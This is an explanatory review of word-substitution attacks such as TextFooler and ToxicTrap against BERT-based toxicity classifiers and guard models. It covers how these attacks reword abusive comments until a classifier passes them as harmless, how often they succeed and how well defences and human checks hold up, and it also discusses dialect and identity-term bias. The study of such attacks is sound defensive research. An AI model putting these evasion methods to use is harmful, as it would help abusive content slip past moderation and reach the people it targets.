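Sentence similarity was no better at showing whether the meaning had changed. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per text and compared the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the network that TextFooler uses. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. The encoder processes a window of about 15 words, most of which are the same in both versions, and developers rarely train such networks to tell nearly identical sentences apart. Researchers still rely on the score. For example, *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses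 it to measure how well a new attack preserves meaning.

TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original text instead and kept the threshold almost the same, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

### Success rates with stricter filters

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes to a text preserved its meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the researchers' standard of 4 ("agree"). They used further ratings to choose stricter limits for TFAdjusted, their modified version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and added a grammar checker.

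| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, raising the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

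Loose filters also explain why TextFooler seemed better than the older evolutionary attack by Alzantot and colleagues. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters, the evolutionary search succeeded slightly more often but needed more than 40 times as many queries. Its success rate was 95.0% against 91.1% for TextFooler's search with TextFooler's filters, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the stricter filters.

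Some of the lost successes were cases where the new wording justified a different label. One review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT classified it as negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", which turned the criticism into faint praise, and BERT classified the new version as positive. TFAdjusted found no acceptable way to change BERT's label for this review.

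Published success rates of 80% or 90% therefore greatly overstate how often real synonyms flip BERT's label, but TFAdjusted's rates of 5% to 14% are also inexact. They may be too high, because the grammar checker misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form, the checker found only about one error per sentence. The rates may also be too low, because Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted some replacements that the stricter limits would exclude.

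### Reversing an attack by changing more words

Hauser and colleagues also tried to defend BERT. During training, they added copies of the texts, replacing up to 40% of the words in each copy with neighbours from the embedding space. They chose the words to replace from those most important to the model. To classify a text with the trained model, a post-processing step makes eight versions of it, each with a random 40% of the words (apart from stop words) replaced with neighbours. The model scores all eight, adds up the scores for each label and picks the label with the highest total. An attack depends on particular words, so replacing some of them at random often restores the original label.

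The extra training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. Post-processing then reduced it to 3.9% and 4.4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended up below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted these attacks to more similar words, which by itself cut their success rates on AG News to about 16% and 21%.

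These results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it. The attacks targeted the model without post-processing, which Hauser and colleagues applied afterwards. A real attacker would query the whole system. Hauser and colleagues expect that attacks would remain difficult because the randomness makes the important words harder to find, but they didn't test this.

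The defence is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main argument. If the replacement words change the meaning, as the paper argues, a model that ignores them may miss changes that matter. Hauser and colleagues concede that a text with 40% of its words replaced may no longer be a valid input, but argue that the attacks have the same freedom.

### The flips that survive

Some valid flips remain even under strict rules. BERT correctly rated the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but when TFAdjusted changed "film" to "films", the rating became positive. No reader would take the new sentence as praise for the film. Another remaining flip, caused by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits", is less impressive because BERT was only 61% confident in its original label.

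Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check altered texts from several attacks and kept those for which at least four of five annotators chose the original label. On short film reviews, automatic filtering followed by this check cut TextFooler's success rate from 95% to 9%. The automatic filtering removed between 60% and 80% of the examples because they didn't fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words. The annotators' check then kept between a third and a half of the rest. The abstract therefore overstates the problem when it says that around 90% of the examples changed the meaning or misled annotators.

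The surviving texts also fooled other models. The larger version of BERT averaged 42% across five tasks on those produced by TextFooler, and the best model tested averaged 67%. Wang and colleagues had selected texts that fool several models, so these scores are weak evidence of how common such texts are. But they show that some of BERT's errors aren't due to nonsensical replacements, so the title *BERT is Robust!* overstates its robustness.

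### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

A second reply is that someone trying to get past a filter doesn't need synonyms, because an abusive comment only has to stay abusive. TextFooler does much better by that standard. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), TextFooler flipped RoBERTa's label on 99.4% of 170 IMDB reviews, and readers found that 93% of the altered reviews kept their original sentiment. In one review, TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". That is a bad synonym, but readers still gave the review the lowest sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was so negative. Crowdworkers who tried to fool the model themselves succeeded on only 49% of the reviews, and 58% of their successes kept the sentiment.

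Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar result for TextFooler with shorter reviews and 378 participants. People gave the original label to 85.9% of its altered texts and 88.8% of unaltered texts, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The same altered texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. But not every attack preserved the label so well. Only 55.4% of BAE's texts kept theirs, little better than chance with two labels. Across all nine attacks, people suspected that a computer had changed the wording in 60% of the altered texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Such suspicion would matter more for a phishing email than for an insult.

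The most direct evidence comes from *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), which collected about 940,000 altered versions of toxic comments that toxicity classifiers had passed as harmless. The alterations came from 25 attack variants, some of which misspell words as well as replacing them. Annotators judged 88.5% of a random sample of 200 altered comments to be toxic. One comment that stayed toxic was "Because Sword is an imbecile!", in which "knucklehead" replaced "imbecile". Another, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle", became "We have capable geeks running Seattle", which is no longer toxic, so the classifier was right to pass it.

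The reply therefore largely holds for toxicity, at least for these attacks. The true figure could be higher than 88.5%, because the annotators didn't rate the original comments and may not have considered all of them toxic either.

### Language models as judges

Zhu and colleagues automated the check because 940,000 comments are too many for people to read. They kept a comment only if both a small language model from Mistral and a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier classified it as toxic. The language model was right 76% of the time in their tests. Together with earlier filters for duplicates, grammar and naturalness, this check raised the share of toxic comments from 88.5% to 94.2%.

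The toxicity check that produced this improvement also discarded many toxic comments. It reduced the collection from about 402,000 comments to 265,000. The annotators' samples from before and after the check suggest that it removed roughly 33,000 harmless comments and 104,000 toxic ones. The discarded toxic comments may include some of the most effective attacks, because the check used a toxicity classifier as one of its judges and the attacks were designed to fool such classifiers.

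Stronger language models may judge meaning better, but they can also be unreliable when judging the results of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on a related task, deciding whether a chatbot's reply to an attack was harmful. The judges' performance often fell to nearly random, and their mistakes inflated the reported success rates of many attacks. The study didn't cover synonym swaps, but mistakes in an automatic check of meaning could inflate success rates in the same way.

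## ToxicTrap: toxic comments that a toxicity classifier passes as benign

ToxicTrap is a family of attacks that reword toxic comments until a toxicity classifier labels them benign. In one mild example, a classifier gave "The village idiot" a toxicity score of 92.83%. When ToxicTrap replaced "idiot" with a cruder insult, the score fell to 0.066%. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon described the attacks in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023). They built ToxicTrap from the same kinds of parts as TextFooler but gave it a narrower goal, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the comment benign.

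### Two datasets and three target models

The first dataset comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Bespalov and colleagues describe it as comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Its test set has about 185,000 comments, of which 8,909 (4.8%) are toxic.

The description of the dataset may be wrong. Its total of about 1.85 million comments and its "sexual explicit" label better fit a later Jigsaw dataset. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 1,804,874 training comments and a "sexual_explicit" label for the later dataset, and TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias* page gives its source as Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform. The attack works the same way on either dataset, but results on "Jigsaw" from different papers may not be comparable.

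The second dataset consists of tweets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for words from a list of hate-speech terms and paid crowdworkers to label a sample as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The workers were told explicitly that a slur alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Because of the keyword search, harmless tweets are rare. The dataset has 24,783 tweets, of which 5.8% are hateful, 77.4% offensive and 16.8% neither (*HateCheck*, 2020).

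Bespalov and colleagues trained three target models. Two are versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained on the Jigsaw comments. One labels each comment as toxic or benign, and the other can give a comment several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat". The third has BERT's architecture and sorts tweets into the three categories.

ToxicTrap attacks only toxic texts that the target model classifies as toxic. Sites mostly use these classifiers to filter out abuse, so the people with a reason to reword their comments are those whose abuse would otherwise be caught.

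This choice hides a large weakness in the binary Jigsaw model, which detected only 59.76% of the toxic comments before any attack. The tweet model detected 96.62%.

### The goal with one label and with several

An ordinary attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. For the tweet model, that would include changing "hateful" to "offensive", which is little use to someone whose tweet gets blocked either way. ToxicTrap has a stricter goal. If F is the classifier, x the original text, x′ the altered text and b the benign label, the attack succeeds when

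F(x) ≠ b and F(x′) = b.

The model with several labels gives each label a separate score between 0 and 1, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. A comment can therefore score above 0.5 for both "benign" and "insult", so the attack succeeds only if the benign score rises above 0.5 and every toxic score falls below 0.5.

The search also needs to know whether a swap has brought it closer to that goal. ToxicTrap measures progress with the sum

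s(benign) + Σ [1 − s(t)], over all toxic labels t,

where s is the score for a label. Suppose a comment scores 0.05 for "benign", 0.90 for "insult", 0.70 for "threat" and 0.10 for each of the other three toxic labels. The sum is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 2.70 = 3.15, out of a possible 6. One swap lowers "insult" to 0.40 and raises "benign" to 0.30, which brings the sum to 3.90. The search keeps this swap although the attack hasn't succeeded yet. A second swap lowers "threat" to 0.20 and raises "benign" to 0.70. The sum is now 4.80, all the scores are on the right side of 0.5, and the search stops. (These scores are invented.)

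ToxicTrap otherwise resembles TextFooler, but it ranks words by replacing them with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting them. It also filters by part of speech, requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, and changes at most 10% of the words.

### Results with synonyms alone

The table gives the attack success rates when ToxicTrap could only replace whole words. The neighbours in the first three rows come from an embedding space adjusted for synonyms, like TextFooler's.

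| Source of replacements | Jigsaw, binary | Jigsaw, several labels | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest neighbours | 86.04% | 84.33% | 33.65% |
| 20 nearest neighbours | 96.75% | 95.92% | 66.70% |
| 50 nearest neighbours | 98.38% | 97.91% | 69.99% |
| WordNet | 89.59% | 87.72% | 56.66% |
| BERT's guesses | 93.29% | 92.73% | 65.23% |

Bespalov and colleagues recommend 20 neighbours, because 50 adds little and takes at least 50% more queries. With 20, the attack changed an average of 6.68% of the words in the binary Jigsaw task, 6.89% in the task with several labels and 18.85% in the tweets. It needed 41 to 44 queries per text, so a limit on how often a user can resubmit a comment would have to be quite strict to stop it.

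If every author used this attack, the binary Jigsaw model would catch only about 2% of toxic comments, counting those it already missed without the attack. The tweet model would still catch about 32%. One likely reason for the difference is that 83% of the tweets are hateful or offensive, so a model trained on them is more inclined to label a tweet toxic and requires stronger evidence to label it harmless.

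The paper's headline success rate of over 98% on the model with several labels comes from a stronger version of the attack, which can also misspell words or replace letters with lookalikes. This version succeeded on 99.27% of texts in the binary Jigsaw task, 98.75% in the task with several labels and 72.23% of the tweets. These rates are only two to six percentage points higher than those achieved with synonyms alone.

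With beam search, a more thorough method, the stronger version succeeded on 90.07% of tweets but needed 442 queries per tweet, compared with 48 for greedy search. Many of the tweets on which greedy search failed could evidently still be altered to pass as benign.

### How 10% became 18%

An average of 18.85% of words changed looks impossible under a limit of 10%. Part of the explanation is rounding. Bespalov and colleagues built ToxicTrap with the TextAttack library, and the code of TextAttack allows an attack to change

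max(⌈0.1 × n⌉, m)

words in a text of n words, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and m is a minimum that the researcher can set. The default minimum is one. "The village idiot" has three words, so the attack may replace one of them, which is 33% of the text. In an 11-word tweet it may replace two, or 18%.

Rounding probably isn't the whole explanation. When Bespalov and colleagues attacked a tweet classifier that they had trained to resist ToxicTrap, the attack changed an average of 33.07% of the words. If the minimum allowance were one word, the attack could change a third of the words only in texts of three words or fewer, and few tweets are that short. A higher minimum would explain the figure. *A2T*, a related attack also in the TextAttack library, has the same 10% limit but always allows four changes, enough to alter a third of a 12-word tweet. Bespalov and colleagues don't state their minimum.

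The limit therefore does little to keep the altered version of a short text close to the original. One replacement in a short tweet can remove the only offensive word, whereas a long comment may keep most of its abuse after two replacements.

### Comments that stopped being toxic

Bespalov and colleagues write that the altered texts are toxic, but they do not report having people check this. Several of their published examples are no longer toxic, so the classifier correctly labeled them benign.

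Bespalov and colleagues recommend using a part-of-speech filter in the attack because it improves the grammar, but in one case the filter removed the more valid of two attacks. A Twitter user was glad that a band hadn't come back for "some shitty arena tour". With the filter, the attack changed "shitty" to "lousy", which leaves a mild complaint. Without it, the attack changed the word to "bollocks", which is ungrammatical but still rude.

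Other replacements lose the meaning of a slur. One tweet called someone a homophobic slur that is also an old word for tiredness. WordNet replaced it with "fatigue", while BERT predicted "wolf" in its place. Neither version insults anyone for being gay. But the slur's nearest neighbours included a British slur with the same meaning, and the classifier wrongly passed that version as benign.

Sometimes the original label is doubtful. In a tweet that began "My neighbors hate me cuz i smoke weed" and later mentioned "ghetto music", the attack changed "weed" to "pot". The two words are synonyms here, so the model was inconsistent. But many readers wouldn't call either version toxic, and if they're right, the attack corrected a false positive.

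Bespalov and colleagues' judgement of one example can also be questioned. The original tweet called for Jews and "white race traitors" to be "swept clean". The attack replaced "traitors" with "members", a word BERT predicted. They count the result as no longer toxic, even though it still calls for people to be removed by race.

Some of the same researchers later had annotators check the altered texts. In a sample from the collection by Zhu and colleagues, annotators judged 88.5% of the texts still toxic and 79.6% natural. ToxicTrap produced about two thirds of that collection. In one failure, ToxicTrap changed a comment about "sophomoric idiots" who post examples of "their stupidity" on Facebook into one about "sophomoric organisations" and "their achievements".

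If the 88.5% figure also held for synonym attacks on the binary Jigsaw model, the success rate of 96.75% would fall to about 86%. It may fall further, because the collection includes misspelled comments, and a misspelled insult is normally still an insult. The attack would still defeat the classifier on most of the comments the classifier had caught.

### Testing the altered comments on other classifiers

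An attacker may not be able to query a site's classifier even 40 times, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether comments altered to fool one model also fool others. They used the filtered collection, about 94% of which was toxic, and later compared the results with each classifier's misses on unaltered toxic texts.

| Share of toxic texts missed | detoxify | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
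| Jigsaw, unaltered | 9.14% | 24.10% | 43.83% |
| Jigsaw, altered | 36.20% | 21.68% | 77.22% |
| Tweets, unaltered | 17.84% | 24.86% | 26.78% |
| Tweets, altered | 36.13% | 36.41% | 67.37% |

Detoxify is an open-source toxicity classifier, and Llama Guard, tested here in its first version, is Meta's guard model. Both performed much worse on the altered texts. OpenAI's moderation service missed slightly fewer altered Jigsaw comments than unaltered ones, so its 21.68% miss rate on the altered comments, which Zhu and colleagues call an attack success rate, is no evidence that the attack transferred. The comparison is imperfect because the altered texts were all made from toxic texts that another classifier had recognised, and these may be easier to detect than other toxic texts.

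Llama Guard's high miss rate is partly due to how it defines unsafe content. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) found that Llama Guard's successor, Llama Guard 2, recognised only about 6.5% of toxic Jigsaw comments, because its list of unsafe content doesn't cover ordinary rudeness. If a model was never meant to block "idiot", getting a comment past it by changing "idiot" to "knucklehead" isn't a successful attack.

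### Training on the altered texts

The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on altered texts with their correct labels. For each text x with label y and altered version x′, the training tries to reduce

L(F(x), y) + λ × L(F(x′), y),

where L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is and λ sets how much the altered texts count. Bespalov and colleagues first trained a model normally, attacked some of its training texts, added the successful alterations to the training data with their original labels, and trained again. After this, the classifier gave the altered version of "The village idiot" a toxicity score of 86.84%.

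They retrained the models in two ways, one using alterations from a single ToxicTrap attack and the other using alterations from five older attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, which they had adapted to ToxicTrap's goal. They then ran new attacks on the retrained models with the stronger version of ToxicTrap, which can also misspell words. In the table, recall is the share of texts with a given label that the model identifies, averaged over the labels. F1 combines recall with the share of the model's labels that are correct. Both scores are for unaltered texts.

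| Target model | Attacks used in training | Attack success rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | none | 72.23% | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Tweets | one | 11.17% | 0.723 | 0.738 |
| Tweets | five | 6.08% | 0.641 | 0.685 |
| Jigsaw, binary | none | 99.27% | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, binary | one | 60.28% | 0.811 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | none | 98.75% | 0.515 | 0.587 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | one | 71.7% | 0.535 | 0.594 |

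Training against one attack greatly reduced its success on tweets and slightly improved recall. On the Jigsaw comments, the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

Training against five attacks protected the tweet model best but lowered its recall from 0.710 to 0.641. Recall is an average over three labels, and Bespalov and colleagues don't report the labels separately, so the whole drop could come from a loss of about 21 percentage points on one label. A site that blocks both hateful and offensive tweets would be little affected if the model mislabelled more hateful tweets as offensive, but it would block many more harmless tweets if the loss were on those.

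The 6.08% is also weaker evidence than it appears of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The model had never seen ToxicTrap's own alterations, but the adapted TextFooler takes replacements from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the same embedding space, and these include the 20 that ToxicTrap uses. Another of the five attacks replaces letters with lookalikes, as ToxicTrap does.

### False alarms on harmless text

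Adversarial training can teach a classifier to flag harmless phrases, for example if "lousy arena tour" enters the training data with the label "offensive". Removing such examples should reduce false alarms. Zhu and colleagues tested this on DistilBERT by comparing training on altered toxic comments before and after their quality filter. They also altered harmless comments until a classifier flagged them as toxic, and added those to the training data.

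| Added to the Jigsaw training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 74.99% | 56.38% | 81.38% |
| altered toxic texts, unfiltered | 16.55% | 76.31% | 79.24% |
| altered toxic texts, filtered | 14.58% | 75.05% | 80.41% |
| filtered toxic texts and some harmless ones | 12.66% | 65.52% | 81.87% |
| the same, with harmless texts repeated until the numbers match | 16.29% | 53.02% | 82.04% |

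Filtering barely helped, lowering the share of altered harmless texts that the model flagged from 76.31% to 75.05%. Adding altered harmless texts to the training data helped much more. These results suggest that invalid examples cause only a small part of the problem. When every altered text in the training data is toxic, a model can learn to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity. A balanced mixture of altered toxic and harmless texts removes that association, and in this experiment it reduced protection by less than two percentage points compared with filtered toxic texts alone.

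These false-alarm rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience, because Zhu and colleagues chose harmless texts that could fool a classifier. They report a similar pattern for detoxify, which flagged 1.59% of altered harmless texts before adversarial training, 23.02% after it and 3.97% with the balanced mixture. Those percentages match 2, 29 and 5 texts out of 126, the number of altered harmless tweets in the collection's test set, so they probably come from a test on only those 126 tweets.

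Balanced training data also takes longer to produce. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out that attacks on text require searching through many combinations and running slow checks of sentence similarity. Zhu and colleagues needed 29.9 hours to run 20 versions of ToxicTrap on the toxic comments in the Jigsaw test set, but 405.7 hours on the harmless ones.

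### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured a larger drop in accuracy on unaltered comments after adversarial training on Jigsaw. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa with a method that uses the model's internal calculations to choose replacement words. In one example, "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" passed as non-toxic after the method replaced "observations" with "terms", although the insult hadn't changed. After training on altered texts, BERT classified 65.81% of such texts correctly and RoBERTa 59.09%, up from zero. Accuracy on unaltered comments fell by 6.1 percentage points for BERT, to 88.74%, and by 10.9 points for RoBERTa, to 83.56%.

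Only 7.9% of those unaltered comments are toxic, so a model that labelled everything harmless would have been 92.1% accurate. RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of the comments. Even if it missed every toxic comment, it must have flagged more than 9% of the harmless ones, which would make it unusable on most forums.

How much the training lowers accuracy on unaltered texts depends on the data. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the experiment on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3. On this data, the same training raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts from zero to 58.89% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered texts.

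Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried a defence that needs no retraining. Each layer of BERT runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel. They switched off each head in turn to find which contributed most to the attacks' success. With the top two contributors off, RoBERTa classified 73.14% of attacked Jigsaw comments correctly and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy on unaltered ones.

This result is misleading as evidence for a defence against people who disguise abuse. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 Jigsaw comments, but only 583 comments in the pool were originally toxic. At least 88% of the successes therefore made a harmless comment look toxic, the opposite of what ToxicTrap does. The heads that were switched off detect toxicity, so switching them off restores the "harmless" label. When 90% of the test comments were toxic, switching them off lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on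 unaltered text by 36.88 points.

Training against known attacks may also give little protection against new ones. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, altered Jigsaw comments in nine ways, including inserted characters, abbreviations and distracting extra words, but not synonym swaps. BERT classifiers trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but often no better than chance on others. ContiGuard retrains the classifier as each new kind appears, keeps some old examples to preserve performance on earlier kinds, and uses a language model to interpret each altered comment. Its average accuracy was 86.47%, against 85.88% for a BERT classifier trained on all nine kinds at once. Without the language model's interpretations, it reached 81.97%.

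Another approach is to run the classifier on several versions of each text. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to reword each incoming text several times, then judge the text by the classifier's average score across the original and the rewordings. If an altered comment scores 0.10 but four rewordings score 0.80 each, the average is 0.66 and the comment is flagged. Hauser and colleagues' defence works on the same principle but creates the versions by replacing words at random.

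In a test on tweets that spread rumours, the stricter version of TextFooler succeeded in 58.28% of its attacks on an ordinary BERT classifier. Adversarial training reduced this only to 48.70%, while averaging over rewordings reduced it to 16.36%. Averaging worked less well against an attack that uses a language model to rephrase the text, which still succeeded 23.34% of the time. A site using it would also have to run a language model on every comment, including the great majority that nobody has tried to disguise.

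## Spellings, slang and dialect that moderated users write themselves

Programs wrote the altered comments in the previous section. Forum users also disguise abuse, usually without seeing a classifier's scores. Others aren't trying to hide anything but write in a spelling or dialect that a classifier handles badly.

### Altered spellings in real posts

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected altered spellings from about 18 million sentences in nine datasets, which they chose for their offensive text. They coded every word by its sound, using an extended version of Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. Two spellings count as variants of one word if they share a code and differ by only a few single-character edits.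 They found more than 600,000 variants, such as "republikan" and "dirrrty".

The method compares sound and spelling but not meaning. Some variants add an insult, such as "democRATs", which a toxicity classifier should score as more toxic than "democrats".

Le and colleagues also checked whether people use the misspellings that older attack programs produce. One of these programs, TextBugger, imitates typing errors. At least 50 people on Reddit had used 51.6% of its variants of five common swear words, but only 7.1% of its variants of more than 3,000 offensive words appeared in 34 million news comments. Two other programs scored between 0% and 3.2% on these tests. The variants collected from real posts scored 82.4% and 55.7%, partly because the collection itself includes millions of online news comments. A test based on machine-made misspellings may therefore consist largely of misspellings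 that people don't use.

Some writers stretch a word only for emphasis. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of such spellings, counts a text as altered whether or not the spelling changes a model's answer.

Le and colleagues tested how these spellings affect a classifier when nobody has chosen them to fool it, by replacing random words in 200 toxic comments with collected variants. Precision for Google's Perspective service fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each comment, and to 0.82 when they altered half. Precision normally means the share of flagged texts that are toxic, which would always be 1 in a sample of only toxic comments, so the figure is probably the share that Perspective caught. If so, it missed 18% of the comments with half their words altered, up from 5% with none altered, although few people respell that many words. The drop was much larger when a program chose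 the spellings to fool the model. A BERT classifier that Le and colleagues trained on real altered spellings from a separate set of comments stayed fairly consistent under the random changes.

### Coded words and slang

A respelled insult still looks or sounds like the original, but a coded word may have no visible connection to what it stands for. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers substantially lowered messages' Perspective scores by adding widely known antisemitic codes. A moderator who knew the codes would have understood the messages. The experiment did not measure how often people use codes or how much coded abuse gets through.

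Developers could use a language model to generate examples of abusive wording, but these differ from what people write. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, 2025), five models turned neutral or merely negative sentences into toxic ones. The generated datasets contained between 293 and 386 different insults, compared with 390 in the human-written data. The models also repeated insults more often, and one used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common insult in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

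Pletenev and colleagues then trained models to remove toxicity from text, and those trained on generated data did worse than those trained on human data. The researchers blame the lack of variety, but the number of different insults can't be the whole explanation. The dataset with 386 insults produced a combined quality score of 0.338, while one with only 310 produced 0.459, close to the 0.481 from human data. The dataset with 386 was made by adding insults to film reviews that were already negative, which often distorted their meaning.

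A model may not have learned regional slang. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven models on 377 slang phrases from Indian and Australian English, such as "prepone", which means to move an event to an earlier time. Each model had to choose the phrase hidden in a sentence from four options. The models were right 49% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and did better on Indian phrases (54%) than on Australian ones (44%). When they had to produce the phrase without options, they succeeded only 2% to 4% of the time, but this test is harsh because other words often fit the gap.

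The largest of these models had 8 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the best current chatbots. It is more relevant to existing moderation systems, because the seven models included BERT and RoBERTa, which developers use to build many text classifiers.

### Harmless tweets that look offensive to a classifier

African American English is a dialect that many African Americans use, including online. In late 2018, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand both sentences as harmless, according to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019).

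Sap and colleagues studied this problem in two datasets. One was the set of keyword-selected tweets that ToxicTrap later attacked, and the other contained about 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race. In both datasets, annotators gave toxic labels more often to tweets in African American English. The dialect's correlation with the label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the second.

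They then trained an LSTM classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on tweets in African American English with its errors on "white-aligned" tweets, whose wording is more typical of white Americans.

| Training data | Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | labelled "offensive" when annotators had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First dataset | labelled "none" when annotators had not | 1.1% | 7.9% |
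| Second dataset | labelled "abusive" when annotators had not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second dataset | labelled "none" when annotators had not | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both kinds of error favored white-aligned tweets, which the classifiers were less likely to flag wrongly and more likely to pass when annotators had objected to them. But the figures aren't exact rates of harmless tweets removed and abusive tweets missed. The 46.3% was calculated partly from hate speech, which has its own label in the first dataset, and the 30.5% partly from spam.

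Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was right on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of white-aligned tweets. Annotators had labelled most tweets in that dataset offensive, especially those in African American English, so a classifier that overused the label still usually matched their labels on those tweets.

The error rates may even understate the bias, because Sap and colleagues measured them against the annotators' labels. If an annotator wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier also labeled it offensive, the classifier's answer counts as correct.

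Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators. Without any information about dialect, crowdworkers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when the workers saw an estimate of the dialect, and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. The instructions may have caused part of this drop, because they told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English. Sap and colleagues also note that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

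The classifiers' scores also differed by dialect on tweets outside their training data. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap was smaller when Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by the race that users had reported in a survey, with averages of 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. One likely reason is that many African Americans tweet partly or wholly in other varieties of English. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group.

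In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual dataset.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the Standard American English tweets. The model also flagged more of the African American English tweets at almost every threshold. But Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and didn't match them by topic, so differences in content may explain part of the gap.

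### Words that name a group

The subject of a comment can also affect its toxicity score. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

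A rough calculation shows what a model could learn from this. In the test set, which came from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held for the training data, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic is

P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same formula gives about 0.06 for "heterosexual", which appeared in 0.02% of toxic comments and 0.03% of all comments. "Gay" is therefore useful evidence of toxicity within this dataset, but not when a gay man uses it to introduce himself.

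Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and filled them with 51 identity terms. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t, they calculated the false positive rate FPRₜ, the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged, and compared it with the rate FPR for all terms together. They summarised the differences as

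Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over all terms t.

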